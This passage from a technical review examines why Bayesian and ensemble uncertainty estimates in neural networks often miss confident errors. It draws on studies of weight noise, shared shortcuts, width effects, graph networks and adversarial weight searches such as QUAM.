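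The main experiment used four language models and two question sets. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The table shows each score's average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Model's own assessment of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |

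On TriviaQA, the epistemic estimate performed close to chance. On TruthfulQA, the combined score was the best of those tested, but most of its performance came from the aleatoric part. Adding the epistemic part raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63. Results varied considerably between models, and for Phi-4 the epistemic estimate alone reached 0.63.

Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be equally confident in true and false claims it has memorised, whereas in a misconception a popular answer competes with a true one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the equal-variance assumption could also be at fault.

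Saturation is another possible explanation. With two possible outputs and the same logit sensitivity, saturation makes the squared gradient of the probability about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A wrong name produced with high confidence would therefore usually get a low uncertainty score.

### Cases where perturbation helped

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, perturb a language model inside its layers:

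1. Draw random numbers between 0 and a small maximum, such as 0.07.
2. Add them to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers, which has about the same effect as changing some of the weights.
3. Generate an answer with the perturbed model, choosing words at random in the usual way.
4. Repeat until there are ten answers, and compute the entropy of the final results.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the noise raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.716 to 0.761 with Llama-2-7B-chat. Accuracy was 23.6% without noise and 24.1% with it. The AUROC improved by 0.02 to 0.07 for all five models in the study.

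The entropy of the answers is not mutual information, because it reflects both the random weights and the random choice of words. But Liu and colleagues also ran the model without random word choice, so only the noise could change the answer. The answers still varied more when the majority answer was wrong, which is direct evidence that small perturbations can expose mistakes.

On TriviaQA, the gains were at most 0.02, and practically zero for one model. Liu and colleagues suggest that arithmetic benefits more because uncertainty accumulates over many reasoning steps, while a trivia answer takes only a few words. Factual recall seems to be a hard case for weight noise, given these small gains and the near-chance result of Grünefeld and colleagues.

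Robot control seems to be easier. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They made four perturbed copies of a trained network by adding random low-rank matrices to its weights, then measured how much the copies' planned movements differed from one another and from the original's. Each copy kept the same perturbation throughout a task, and only the original network controlled the robot.

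In 6,000 simulated runs with objects moved, backgrounds changed or appearances altered, the weight-noise score detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866. Drawing several movements from the unperturbed network averaged 0.814 and did worse than weight noise in all 12 groups of tasks. A score based on the entropy of the planned positions under fixed weights averaged 0.843 but did better than weight noise in six of the groups. On a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and was tested with a black one, weight noise reached 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar images.

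This may have worked partly because movements are continuous numbers. They don't pass through softmax, so neither the ceiling nor saturation limits their variance. The copies can also disagree at many steps of a failed task.

### How much noise?

Too little noise changes no answers, and too much changes correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 3 logits when the model makes an error, and the right answer leads by 6 when the model is correct. The table shows how often at least one of 30 samples gives a different answer.

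| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors with a dissenting sample | Correct predictions with a dissenting sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically none | practically none |
| 2 | 87% | 4% |
| 10 | practically all | practically all |

At a standard deviation of 10, about 27% of the samples get a normally correct prediction wrong.

Lee and Har found this pattern on their real robot. The AUROC rose from 0.720 at a noise strength of 0.05 to 0.750 at 0.10, then fell to 0.655 at 0.20 and 0.400 at 0.30. The sweep used only 30 runs, so the small differences mean little and 0.400 is compatible with chance, but the fall from 0.750 is large. The best strength also depends on the model. In simulation, it was 0.6 for one network and 0.05 for another.

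The right amount of noise also depends on the layer. Liu and colleagues got the best results with a maximum of 0.05 in the upper layers of a language model but only 0.01 in the lower ones, where the noise has more layers to pass through.

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a trained adapter and search for the largest acceptable variance, using a single noise level for the whole distribution. They prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to a form of variational inference. However, as with SWAG's learning rate, a limit chosen by average performance may be too low to reveal rare confident errors.

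In the table, noise separates the errors from the correct predictions because the errors start closer to the decision boundary, so the confidence of a single run would separate them too. If an error has a logit difference of 6, like the correct predictions, no amount of noise will distinguish it from them unless the random weights move its logits more than theirs.

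## Why do all the weight samples make the same mistake?

All the weight samples can make the same mistake because they share the training data, labels, architecture and training procedure, and an error from any of these need not make them disagree. Drawing more samples, or drawing them from a more accurate posterior, may measure the disagreement more precisely without increasing it. Even samples from the exact posterior can agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

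### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose someone repeats a whole training process many times, each time with a new dataset from the same source and a new random start. Write f(x) for the correct value at input x, f̂(x) for the prediction from one training run and f̄(x) for the mean prediction over all runs. If the observed value y is f(x) plus noise of variance σ²(x), the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f(x)-f(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

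Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use this kind of decomposition to argue that current methods measure only part of epistemic uncertainty. The noise is aleatoric, while bias and variance are both epistemic because more data or a better model could reduce either. Disagreement between predictions can at best measure the variance.

For example, suppose the correct value is 3 and the training runs give predictions with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01. The expected squared error beyond the noise is 1.01, but even a perfect estimate of the variance is only 0.01. Comparing the predictions with one another cannot reveal the remaining 1, because that would require knowing the correct value.

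The same split exists for the log loss used in classification, with divergences in place of squared differences:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \hat p_y\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p^*) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p^*\,\|\,\hat p)\right]$$

Here p contains the true class probabilities, p̂ is the prediction from one training run, and p̄* is the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example, four weight samples gave class A a probability of about 0.98 when B was correct. If networks trained on other datasets did the same, nearly all of the 3.91 nats of regret would be bias.

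Disagreement usually misses some of the variance too. Write D for the dataset and γ for the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The variance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat f] = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f \mid D)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat f \mid D]\right)$$

All the members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their spread estimates only the part of the variance due to random choices in training. A Bayesian could fairly object that a posterior describes what remains unknown given one dataset and isn't meant to predict how results vary between datasets, but the spread still leaves out the bias.

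### A curve that ten networks fit wrongly

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate both gaps on artificial data from the function

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon] = x^4$$

with x between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through about seven and a half full waves with almost no noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth but noisy. The inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts only about 18% of them below 0.4, so a training set of 100 points has roughly 18 points to show all those waves.

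They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units. They also drew 20 new datasets from the same function, trained ten networks on each from different random starts, and used the variance across these 200 networks as a reference for the full variance.

The ensemble failed to follow the waves on the left, yet its epistemic uncertainty stayed low there. The table gives averages over the whole test set. The variance is in squared units and the bias is not, so it is fairer to compare the bias with the square root of the variance.

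| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

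The ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and a third with 500. Its standard deviation was 0.08 with 100 examples and 0.06 with 500, smaller than its bias in both cases. Differences in training length may explain some of the shortfall, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

In the paper's table, Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo overestimate uncertainty, with values far above the reference, although the main text puts every method below it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to a failure to learn the function. Such a large spread would prevent confident errors but also make correct predictions look uncertain.

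On records of New York taxi trips, the ensemble did better. Jiménez and colleagues built a reference from 500 networks, training five on each of 100 separate parts of the training data. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random choices in training. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, about two-thirds of the total and close to the part that came from random choices.

The bias does leave a trace in the aleatoric estimate. When a network learns to predict its own noise level σ̂², it fits the squared errors on the training data, so

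$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\sigma^2(x)\right] = (f(x)-\hat f(x))^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

On the left of the curve, the networks' noise estimates were therefore high where there was hardly any noise. The uncertainty was wrongly labelled as noise, but the total was high, so a user would have had a warning. The same should happen in classification when a network cannot fit its training labels, because spreading probability across the classes lowers the loss. A confident error therefore requires a bias that the training data do not reveal.

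### More members leave a shared error in place

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, model a shared error directly. The logit of ensemble member m is

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, μ is the usual margin, u is an error common to all members and ε_m is the member's own error. Averaging M members divides the variance of the individual errors by M but leaves u unchanged. In the main simulations, μ is 1 and u has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average logit of an unlimited number of members would then still have the wrong sign in 2.3% of cases.

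Disagreement can help in this model because the individual errors have a larger standard deviation on some inputs (τ₁) than on others (τ₀). A large spread suggests that the input is one of the difficult ones. But Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at a given average logit, the two kinds of input differ in error probability by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of u. With τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 1.8, the limit for 50 members is about 6 percentage points. More members make the difficult inputs easier to recognise, but recognising them says less about whether the answer is wrong.

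In simulations with these values, a reviewer checked either the 10% of cases with the most disagreement or the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing cases by disagreement caught fewer errors, by 13 percentage points with three members and by 57 points with 50 members. The simulations averaged probabilities, whereas the theorem concerns averaged logits, and neither involved trained networks. The model also produces hardly any confident errors. With many members, the average prediction could give the wrong class a probability of 0.9 only if u were more than six standard deviations from its mean.

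Trained models share errors, even when they come from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

However, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. This means that when the vote was wrong, at least one model had the correct answer about nine times in ten, and a measure of disagreement could have detected that. Weight samples from one network are far more alike than 15 separate language models, so it should be rarer for one of them to have the correct answer when the rest are wrong.

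One way to quantify this is the "average wrong agreement" in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025). It is the share of all pairwise comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer:

$$\frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{n,i}=\hat y_{n,j}\neq y_n\right]$$

In the paper's example, five models classify three inputs, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them and different wrong answers in 7. The average wrong agreement is therefore 12/30, or 0.4, and when both models are wrong, they agree 63% of the time (12 of 19).

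### Features that predict the label only in training

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in later use, such as grass in photographs of cows. If all the weight samples rely on the same shortcut, they should fail together. Experiments show that shortcuts can also have the opposite effect.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, grouped the MNIST digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In some training sets, they coloured the images red, green or blue according to class. The networks came to depend on the colour. Accuracy on uncoloured digits was 97% when none of the training images were coloured, 95% when half were, and 41% when all were.

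They then tested ensembles of three networks on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes, and plotted the least confident fifth of the predictions. After training on coloured digits, the three networks were each nearly certain of a different class on most of these images, so mutual information was close to its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. After training on plain digits, mutual information varied widely and the networks fully disagreed on few images.

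The networks probably disagreed because the colour was missing. A rule based on colour doesn't determine the class of an uncoloured image, so each network's answer depends on accidents of its training. If the colour were misleading instead, every network that relied on it should put a red 8 in the class for 1 to 3 with high confidence, and the mutual information should be almost zero. This is a prediction, since Wimmer and colleagues did not test digits in the wrong colour. They do note that a shortcut causes no conflict if all the members adopt the same one.

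Networks can start to agree again even when the cue is missing. In another version, the cue was a single coloured pixel in the corner of the image. The networks disagreed less than with full colouring, and when the pixel predicted the class perfectly, they began to agree again late in training. Wimmer and colleagues call this a sort of model collapse but do not explain it.

Whether networks learn the same shortcut depends on how simple the other available features are. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks from separate random starts on artificial datasets. When several features were equally simple, different networks relied on different ones, and averaging their predictions improved accuracy. On another dataset, the simplest feature was noisier and less predictive than the others, yet all the networks learned essentially the same decision boundary and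 misclassified the same examples.

A shared shortcut is therefore most likely to cause an undetected error when one cue is much easier to learn than the alternatives and a new input contains that cue but belongs to a different class from the one the cue accompanied in training.

### When an exact posterior is confidently wrong

Exact sampling would expose some of these errors but not all. Suppose two rules fit the coloured digits perfectly, one based on colour and the other on shape. Because they fit the training data equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If the prior favours neither, half the exact samples will classify a red 8 by its shape, and mutual information will be high. A deep ensemble in which every member learned the colour rule would miss the error, but better sampling would expose it.

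But if the prior favours the colour rule by 1,000 to 1, so does the exact posterior. Thirty samples then have a 97% chance of including no shape rule. Even with unlimited samples, mutual information would be at most 0.008 nats. Researchers mostly choose priors on the weights of large networks for convenience, and nobody knows in general which rules those priors favour.

Systematic label errors can mislead an exact posterior without any such prior. Suppose annotators label every coyote in a training set "wolf". Let the model have a separate probability of "wolf" for coyotes, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. After n such photographs, the exact posterior gives a new coyote these values:

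| Mislabelled photographs | Averaged prediction for "wolf" | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0004 |

More data of the same kind make the model more confident in its error and the error harder to detect. Random label errors are less dangerous. If annotators mislabel a random 20% of the coyotes, the predicted probability of "coyote" settles near 0.8, so the prediction is still right and has a total uncertainty of 0.5 nats.

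The model class may also exclude the truth, so that no setting of the weights gives the right probabilities. Let p be the process that generates the training labels, and compare two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂ that the prior allows. By Bayes' rule and the law of large numbers, as the number of examples N grows,

$$\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{p(\theta_1\mid D)}{p(\theta_2\mid D)} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\theta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\theta_1})$$

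where both divergences are averages over inputs. The posterior concentrates on the predictions closest to p, even if the closest ones are still wrong. If one setting is better by 0.01 nats per example, then 10,000 examples favour it by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰.

For example, suppose 1% of the photographs in a group show a small mark. The marked photographs belong to class B and the rest to class A. A network that shrinks each photograph before its first layer cannot detect the mark. After 10,000 training examples, its exact posterior gives A a probability of about 0.99 on every photograph in the group, with a mutual information of about 0.00005 nats. The network misclassifies every marked photograph, with a regret of 4.6 nats on each compared with a classifier that can use the mark.

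Jiménez and colleagues expect this last problem to be small for large networks, which can represent almost any function. They emphasise the bias that remains even when the network can represent the right function. This bias comes from limited data and from regularisation, including the prior in a Bayesian network.

Epistemic uncertainty, as usually defined, can be near zero even when a confident prediction is wrong. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes it as the uncertainty that arises when there is not enough data to establish which model generated the data. If the data single out one set of predictions, this uncertainty disappears, even if none of the available models generated the data.

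An exact posterior is confidently wrong about an input when nearly all of its probability is on weight settings that confidently give the same wrong answer. Some of these errors happen by chance. If they are more frequent than the stated confidence implies, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, an assumption has failed. The labels may be systematically wrong, the prior or the model class may make the right answer too improbable, or the new inputs may follow a different rule from the training data.

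### Larger networks often disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that weight samples disagree less when a network has more weights. One might expect them to disagree more, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained networks with two hidden layers, varying the width and the amount of data, and used ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with 30 samples.

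On MNIST, mean mutual information fell for both methods as the networks became wider. It also fell with more training data, as theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on little data had low epistemic uncertainty when they should have had the highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "hole". Accuracy did not drop as the networks grew, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy.

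In ensembles of ten convolutional networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10, mutual information was clearly higher on wrong predictions than on correct ones when the training set was large. With small training sets it was about the same on both, so it gave little indication of which predictions were wrong. Below about a thousand training images, mean mutual information even rose with more data.

The hole also made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. For large networks with little data, mutual information was lower on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC fell below 0.5. The same happened for small networks with a lot of data, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

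The expectation that more weights bring more disagreement is informal, and it could be wrong because many of the additional weight settings may compute nearly the same function. Larger networks were also somewhat more accurate, which could justify a modest fall in uncertainty. Neither point explains why uncertainty was lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

### What averaging does to disagreement

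*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation that starts from a proof about several groups of M networks, all trained independently in the same way. Each group's prediction is the average of its networks' predictions, and the disagreement between groups is measured as the mutual information between the class and the choice of group. As M grows, every group's average approaches the same prediction by the law of large numbers, so the mutual information goes to zero.

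The disagreement between individual networks has not disappeared. The chain rule for mutual information divides it into two parts:

$$I(\text{class};\text{network}) = I(\text{class};\text{group}) + I(\text{class};\text{network}\mid\text{group})$$

As the groups grow, the disagreement moves from the first term on the right to the second. The groups' averages alone are not enough to measure the second term, and the usual formula includes it in aleatoric uncertainty.

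In the earlier example, half of the predictions give A a probability of 0.99 and the other half give B 0.99. Mutual information falls from 0.637 nats when computed across single networks to about 0.04 nats when computed across the averaged predictions of groups of 12. Total uncertainty stays at 0.693 nats. This averaging can therefore hide epistemic uncertainty, but it does not turn an uncertain prediction into a confident error.

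Kirsch confirmed the effect with small networks fitted to a sine curve and with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. He also divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers shrank, and its AUROC for detecting them slowly declined. Part of the drop in mutual information came from comparing fewer predictions, 2 instead of 24, which lowers the estimate even without averaging within groups.

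### Do wide networks average internally?

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like one of these groups. Each unit in a wide layer adds up the outputs of many units in the layer before, and many image networks average over positions in the image. If these sums combine many partly independent predictors, an ensemble of wide networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles. The proof doesn't cover this hypothesis, because it concerns explicit averages of independently trained networks.

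To test the hypothesis, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many. The unfamiliar inputs came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mean mutual information, digits | Mean mutual information, clothing | AUROC for detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
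| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

From the narrowest networks to the widest, mean mutual information fell by about three-quarters on the digits and by half on the clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. The ratio of the clothing mean to the digit mean rose from about 6 to 11, and mutual information ranked clothing above digits slightly more reliably. With a lower threshold, detection could therefore be slightly better in the widest networks than in the narrowest.

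These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations, as Kirsch acknowledges. One candidate is saturation. Kirsch's reported loss on the digits drops from 0.002 to less than 0.000001 as width increases. These figures are presumably medians, because misclassifying 1.5% of the digits would make the mean loss at least 0.01. They still suggest that typical predictions became far more confident, which would shrink mutual information without any internal averaging.

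The entropy results also differ somewhat from what simple averaging would produce. Averaging probabilities leaves total uncertainty unchanged, but in Kirsch's networks the gap in mean total uncertainty between clothing and digits fell from 0.482 to 0.275. Internal averaging acts on activations and logits instead of final probabilities, so this drop doesn't rule out the hypothesis, but the proof is little help in predicting the effect of internal averaging.

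Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and calls it speculative. In that theory, training follows a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, which is the same for every random start. Kirsch infers that all networks end up making identical predictions. That does not follow in general. For training with squared error and small steps, the final prediction is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\left(y - f_0(X)\right)$$

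Here f₀ is the untrained network, X and y are the training inputs and targets, K contains the kernel values between training inputs, and k(x, X) contains the kernel values between x and the training inputs. In the usual set-up, f₀ is random even at infinite width. Its effect cancels at the training inputs but can persist at other inputs, so networks trained from different initial weights can still disagree on those other inputs.

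Kirsch found more direct evidence by extracting several differing sub-networks from one wide network. He notes that this too is consistent with internal averaging but doesn't prove it.

### Graph networks with different weights and the same predictions

Disagreement can also collapse in networks of ordinary size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) trained ensembles of five graph neural networks on eight datasets. These networks handle data such as molecules, road maps and citations, and each node repeatedly combines its features with those of its neighbours. In classification, epistemic uncertainty rarely exceeded 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible entropy. For CiteSeer, a citation dataset with six classes, 0.1 corresponds to 0.18 nats.

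The ensembles did only slightly better than single networks. In classification, they raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image studies. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly the same results. When the test data differed from the training data, the gain was still below 3%.

The members had different weights but computed almost the same function. If their weights had been the same, a network with the average of those weights should have performed as well as any member, but it generally did worse. Measuring variety by the distance between weights would not have revealed the problem.

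Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothing. Combining features with those of neighbouring nodes makes predictions similar across each connection. The members also agree at the training nodes, where they all fit the labels. A difference between members that is zero at those nodes and changes slowly across connections has little room to grow. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the variance of the predictions, summed over all nodes, satisfies

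$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here ρ is a limit on the expected roughness of the predictions, measured by squared differences between connected nodes. E_min is the least roughness possible for a fit to the labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. The proof covers predictions about nodes. Ordinary training is assumed to keep ρ small, and this assumption has some theoretical support.

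On a dataset of traffic speeds, the agreement hurt the ensemble's predictions. Its mean loss was 2.39, compared with 2.51 for a single network and 1.37 for a constant prediction that ignored the input. But a variational network of the same type reached 1.32, so the smoothing did not rule out better uncertainty estimates, and a different way of sampling the weights helped here. The bound cannot explain the difference because it does not account for how networks train.

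The study does not report epistemic uncertainty separately for wrong predictions. On CiteSeer, the ensemble misclassified 29% of the nodes, but most of its total uncertainty was aleatoric and its mean loss was 0.93 nats. Many of the wrong predictions probably had low epistemic uncertainty but were not confident, so a user could still have caught some of them by checking total uncertainty.

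## How do you tell which cause is at work, and what repairs it?

You can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the weight samples start to disagree more on the errors than on equally confident correct predictions. Deep ensembles and targeted searches help when other networks that fit the training data would give a different answer. When nearly all such networks make the same mistake, detecting it requires a signal other than disagreement, such as the input's distance from the training data, though some errors can't be detected that way either.

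### A sequence of tests

The sequence of tests below is a synthesis that no paper discussed here proposes, so its diagnoses are provisional. The tests are ordered from least to most demanding.

The diagnosis starts with undetected errors that have passed the checks for software faults and wrong labels. Each error needs a matching control, a correct prediction with the same averaged confidence. Without these controls, you can't tell whether a change exposes mistakes or just makes every prediction less stable.

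1. For each weight sample, compute the difference between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up. If its standard deviation is clearly larger on the errors than on the controls, the samples do disagree and softmax is hiding it. The repair is to score predictions by this spread instead of by mutual information.
2. Multiply the standard deviation of the weight noise by 2, 4 and 8 without retraining, and note when 5% of the samples change their answer. If the errors change at a smaller multiple than the controls, the noise was too small. For dropout, raise the drop rate at prediction time. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the noise in a linear layer.
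3. Train about five networks on the same data from new random starts. If they disagree on the errors more than on the controls, the original sampler was exploring only one basin.
4. Train more networks on resampled versions of the training data and then, if possible, on data that other people collected and labelled. If resampling changes the answers, the method was missing variation that comes from the data. If the error survives, suspect bias.

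Scaling the noise is no longer informative once validation accuracy falls sharply, because the sampled networks no longer fit what the original network learned. Five new networks also provide little evidence about a single image. If 20% of all training runs would give the right answer, none of the five will about a third of the time. Counting disagreements over a hundred errors is much more reliable.

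Resampling cannot reveal a mistake that every resample contains. If annotators labelled all the coyotes "wolf", every resampled dataset will have the same wrong labels. Independently labelled data can reveal the mistake, provided the new annotators don't follow the same convention. If the model's error persists with the new labels, the remaining possible causes are the architecture, the input resolution and the training procedure.

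### One photograph through the sequence

Suppose a SWAG network classifies a photograph of a modern tram as "bus". The numbers in this example are invented, except for the mutual information and the share of changed answers, which follow from the invented logits.

| Test | Photograph of the tram | Equally confident correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | "Bus" 0.999, mutual information 0.00008 nats | Same confidence, 0.00008 nats |
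| Logit difference | Mean 7.0, standard deviation 0.4 | Mean 7.0, standard deviation 0.4 |
| Noise × 4, 1,000 samples | None change | None change |
| Noise × 8, 1,000 samples | 14 change | 15 change |
| Five new random starts | All answer "bus" | All keep their answer |
| Ten resampled training sets | All answer "bus" | All keep their answer |
| Three networks trained on another city's photographs | All answer "tram" | All keep their answer |

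The logit difference is more than 17 standard deviations from zero, so softmax is not hiding any useful disagreement between the weight samples. Multiplying the weight noise by eight changes the wrong prediction no sooner than it changes the control predictions. Suppose it also cuts validation accuracy from 94% to 71%. Retraining from new initializations and resampling the training data make no difference. Only adding training photographs from other sources corrects the mistake, which suggests that the problem lies in the original collection. That collection may have contained only old-fashioned trams, in which case the repair is to add modern ones.

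The search would have ended at the third test if the five new networks had disagreed. For example, if four had given "bus" a probability of 0.99 and the fifth had given "tram" 0.80, mutual information across the five would have been 0.31 nats, and a deep ensemble would have flagged the photograph.

### More networks, or noise around each one?

A deep ensemble is the direct repair for a sampler that stays in one basin. Five members take five times as much computation as one, both to train and to make each prediction. Adding weight noise around each member might improve the ensemble further, since the samples would then cover several basins and the region around each solution.

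Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using two image collections, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules. They trained each network 30 times, combined the trained networks into ensembles of up to 20 members, and added noise with SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation. The table gives average ranks by the likelihood of the test labels, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The ranking also included two other variants.

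| Members | Plain ensemble | With SWAG noise | With last-layer Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Noise helps a single network a lot, but an ensemble of about ten or more networks does better without it. Drawing more samples doesn't change this, since the scores had levelled off by 200 samples. When Jordahn and colleagues shrank the noise on the two image datasets, the likelihood improved in every case except the five-member SWAG ensemble on CIFAR-10. They had tuned the noise for each network separately, and an ensemble of individually calibrated networks can be underconfident.

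However, likelihood measures average performance across inputs, and in large ensembles local noise still slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Someone worried about rare confident errors might accept the extra memory this requires. A SWAG ensemble that stores 100 deviations per member needs roughly 100 times the memory of a plain ensemble with the same number of members. Neither kind of ensemble helps with the tram, because networks from every new start made the same mistake.

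### Searching for a network that disagrees

Networks trained from different random starting weights may still reach similar solutions. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023), Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues argue that gradient descent first learns the features most strongly correlated with the labels, which draw the weights into a large basin. In their small example, neither dropout nor a deep ensemble found any of the networks that fit the training data well and assign a new point to a particular class.

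Their method, QUAM, looks for such networks on purpose. Given a trained network with weights w and a test input x, it searches for a change δ in the weights that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,w+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ln p(w\mid D)-\ln p(w+\delta\mid D)\le\gamma$$

The D outside the probabilities measures how far two predictions differ, and γ limits how much worse the new weights may fit the training data D. In practice, the program runs one search per class, pushing the prediction for x towards that class while penalising any rise in training loss above the limit. It then averages the divergence from the original prediction over all the networks encountered in these searches, with networks that have a lower training loss counting more.

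Epistemic uncertainty averages a divergence over the posterior, so a region of weights matters when its probability and its divergence are both substantial. For example, if 2% of the posterior changes a prediction from 0.99 to 0.01, that region contributes 0.09 nats, but 30 ordinary samples would miss it 55% of the time. The divergence compares predictions with those of one chosen network rather than with the average, so the entropy of the averaged prediction does not cap the result.

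The table shows AUROCs on ImageNet. The "errors" column measures how well each score separates wrong from correct predictions on ordinary test images. The other columns measure how well each score separates ordinary images from two unusual sets.

| Score | Errors | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUAM | 0.904 | 0.872 | 0.753 |
| Entropy of the original network | 0.867 | 0.792 | 0.626 |
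| Dropout | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.680 |
| Ensemble of networks of different sizes | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.709 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 0.657 | 0.686 | 0.562 |

On ordinary errors, plain entropy beats all three sampling methods, and QUAM is the only disagreement score that improves on it. QUAM's success may still come partly from confidence, since a prediction near a decision boundary is easier to overturn. The AUROC covers errors at all levels of confidence, so it doesn't measure how well the search works on the most confident ones.

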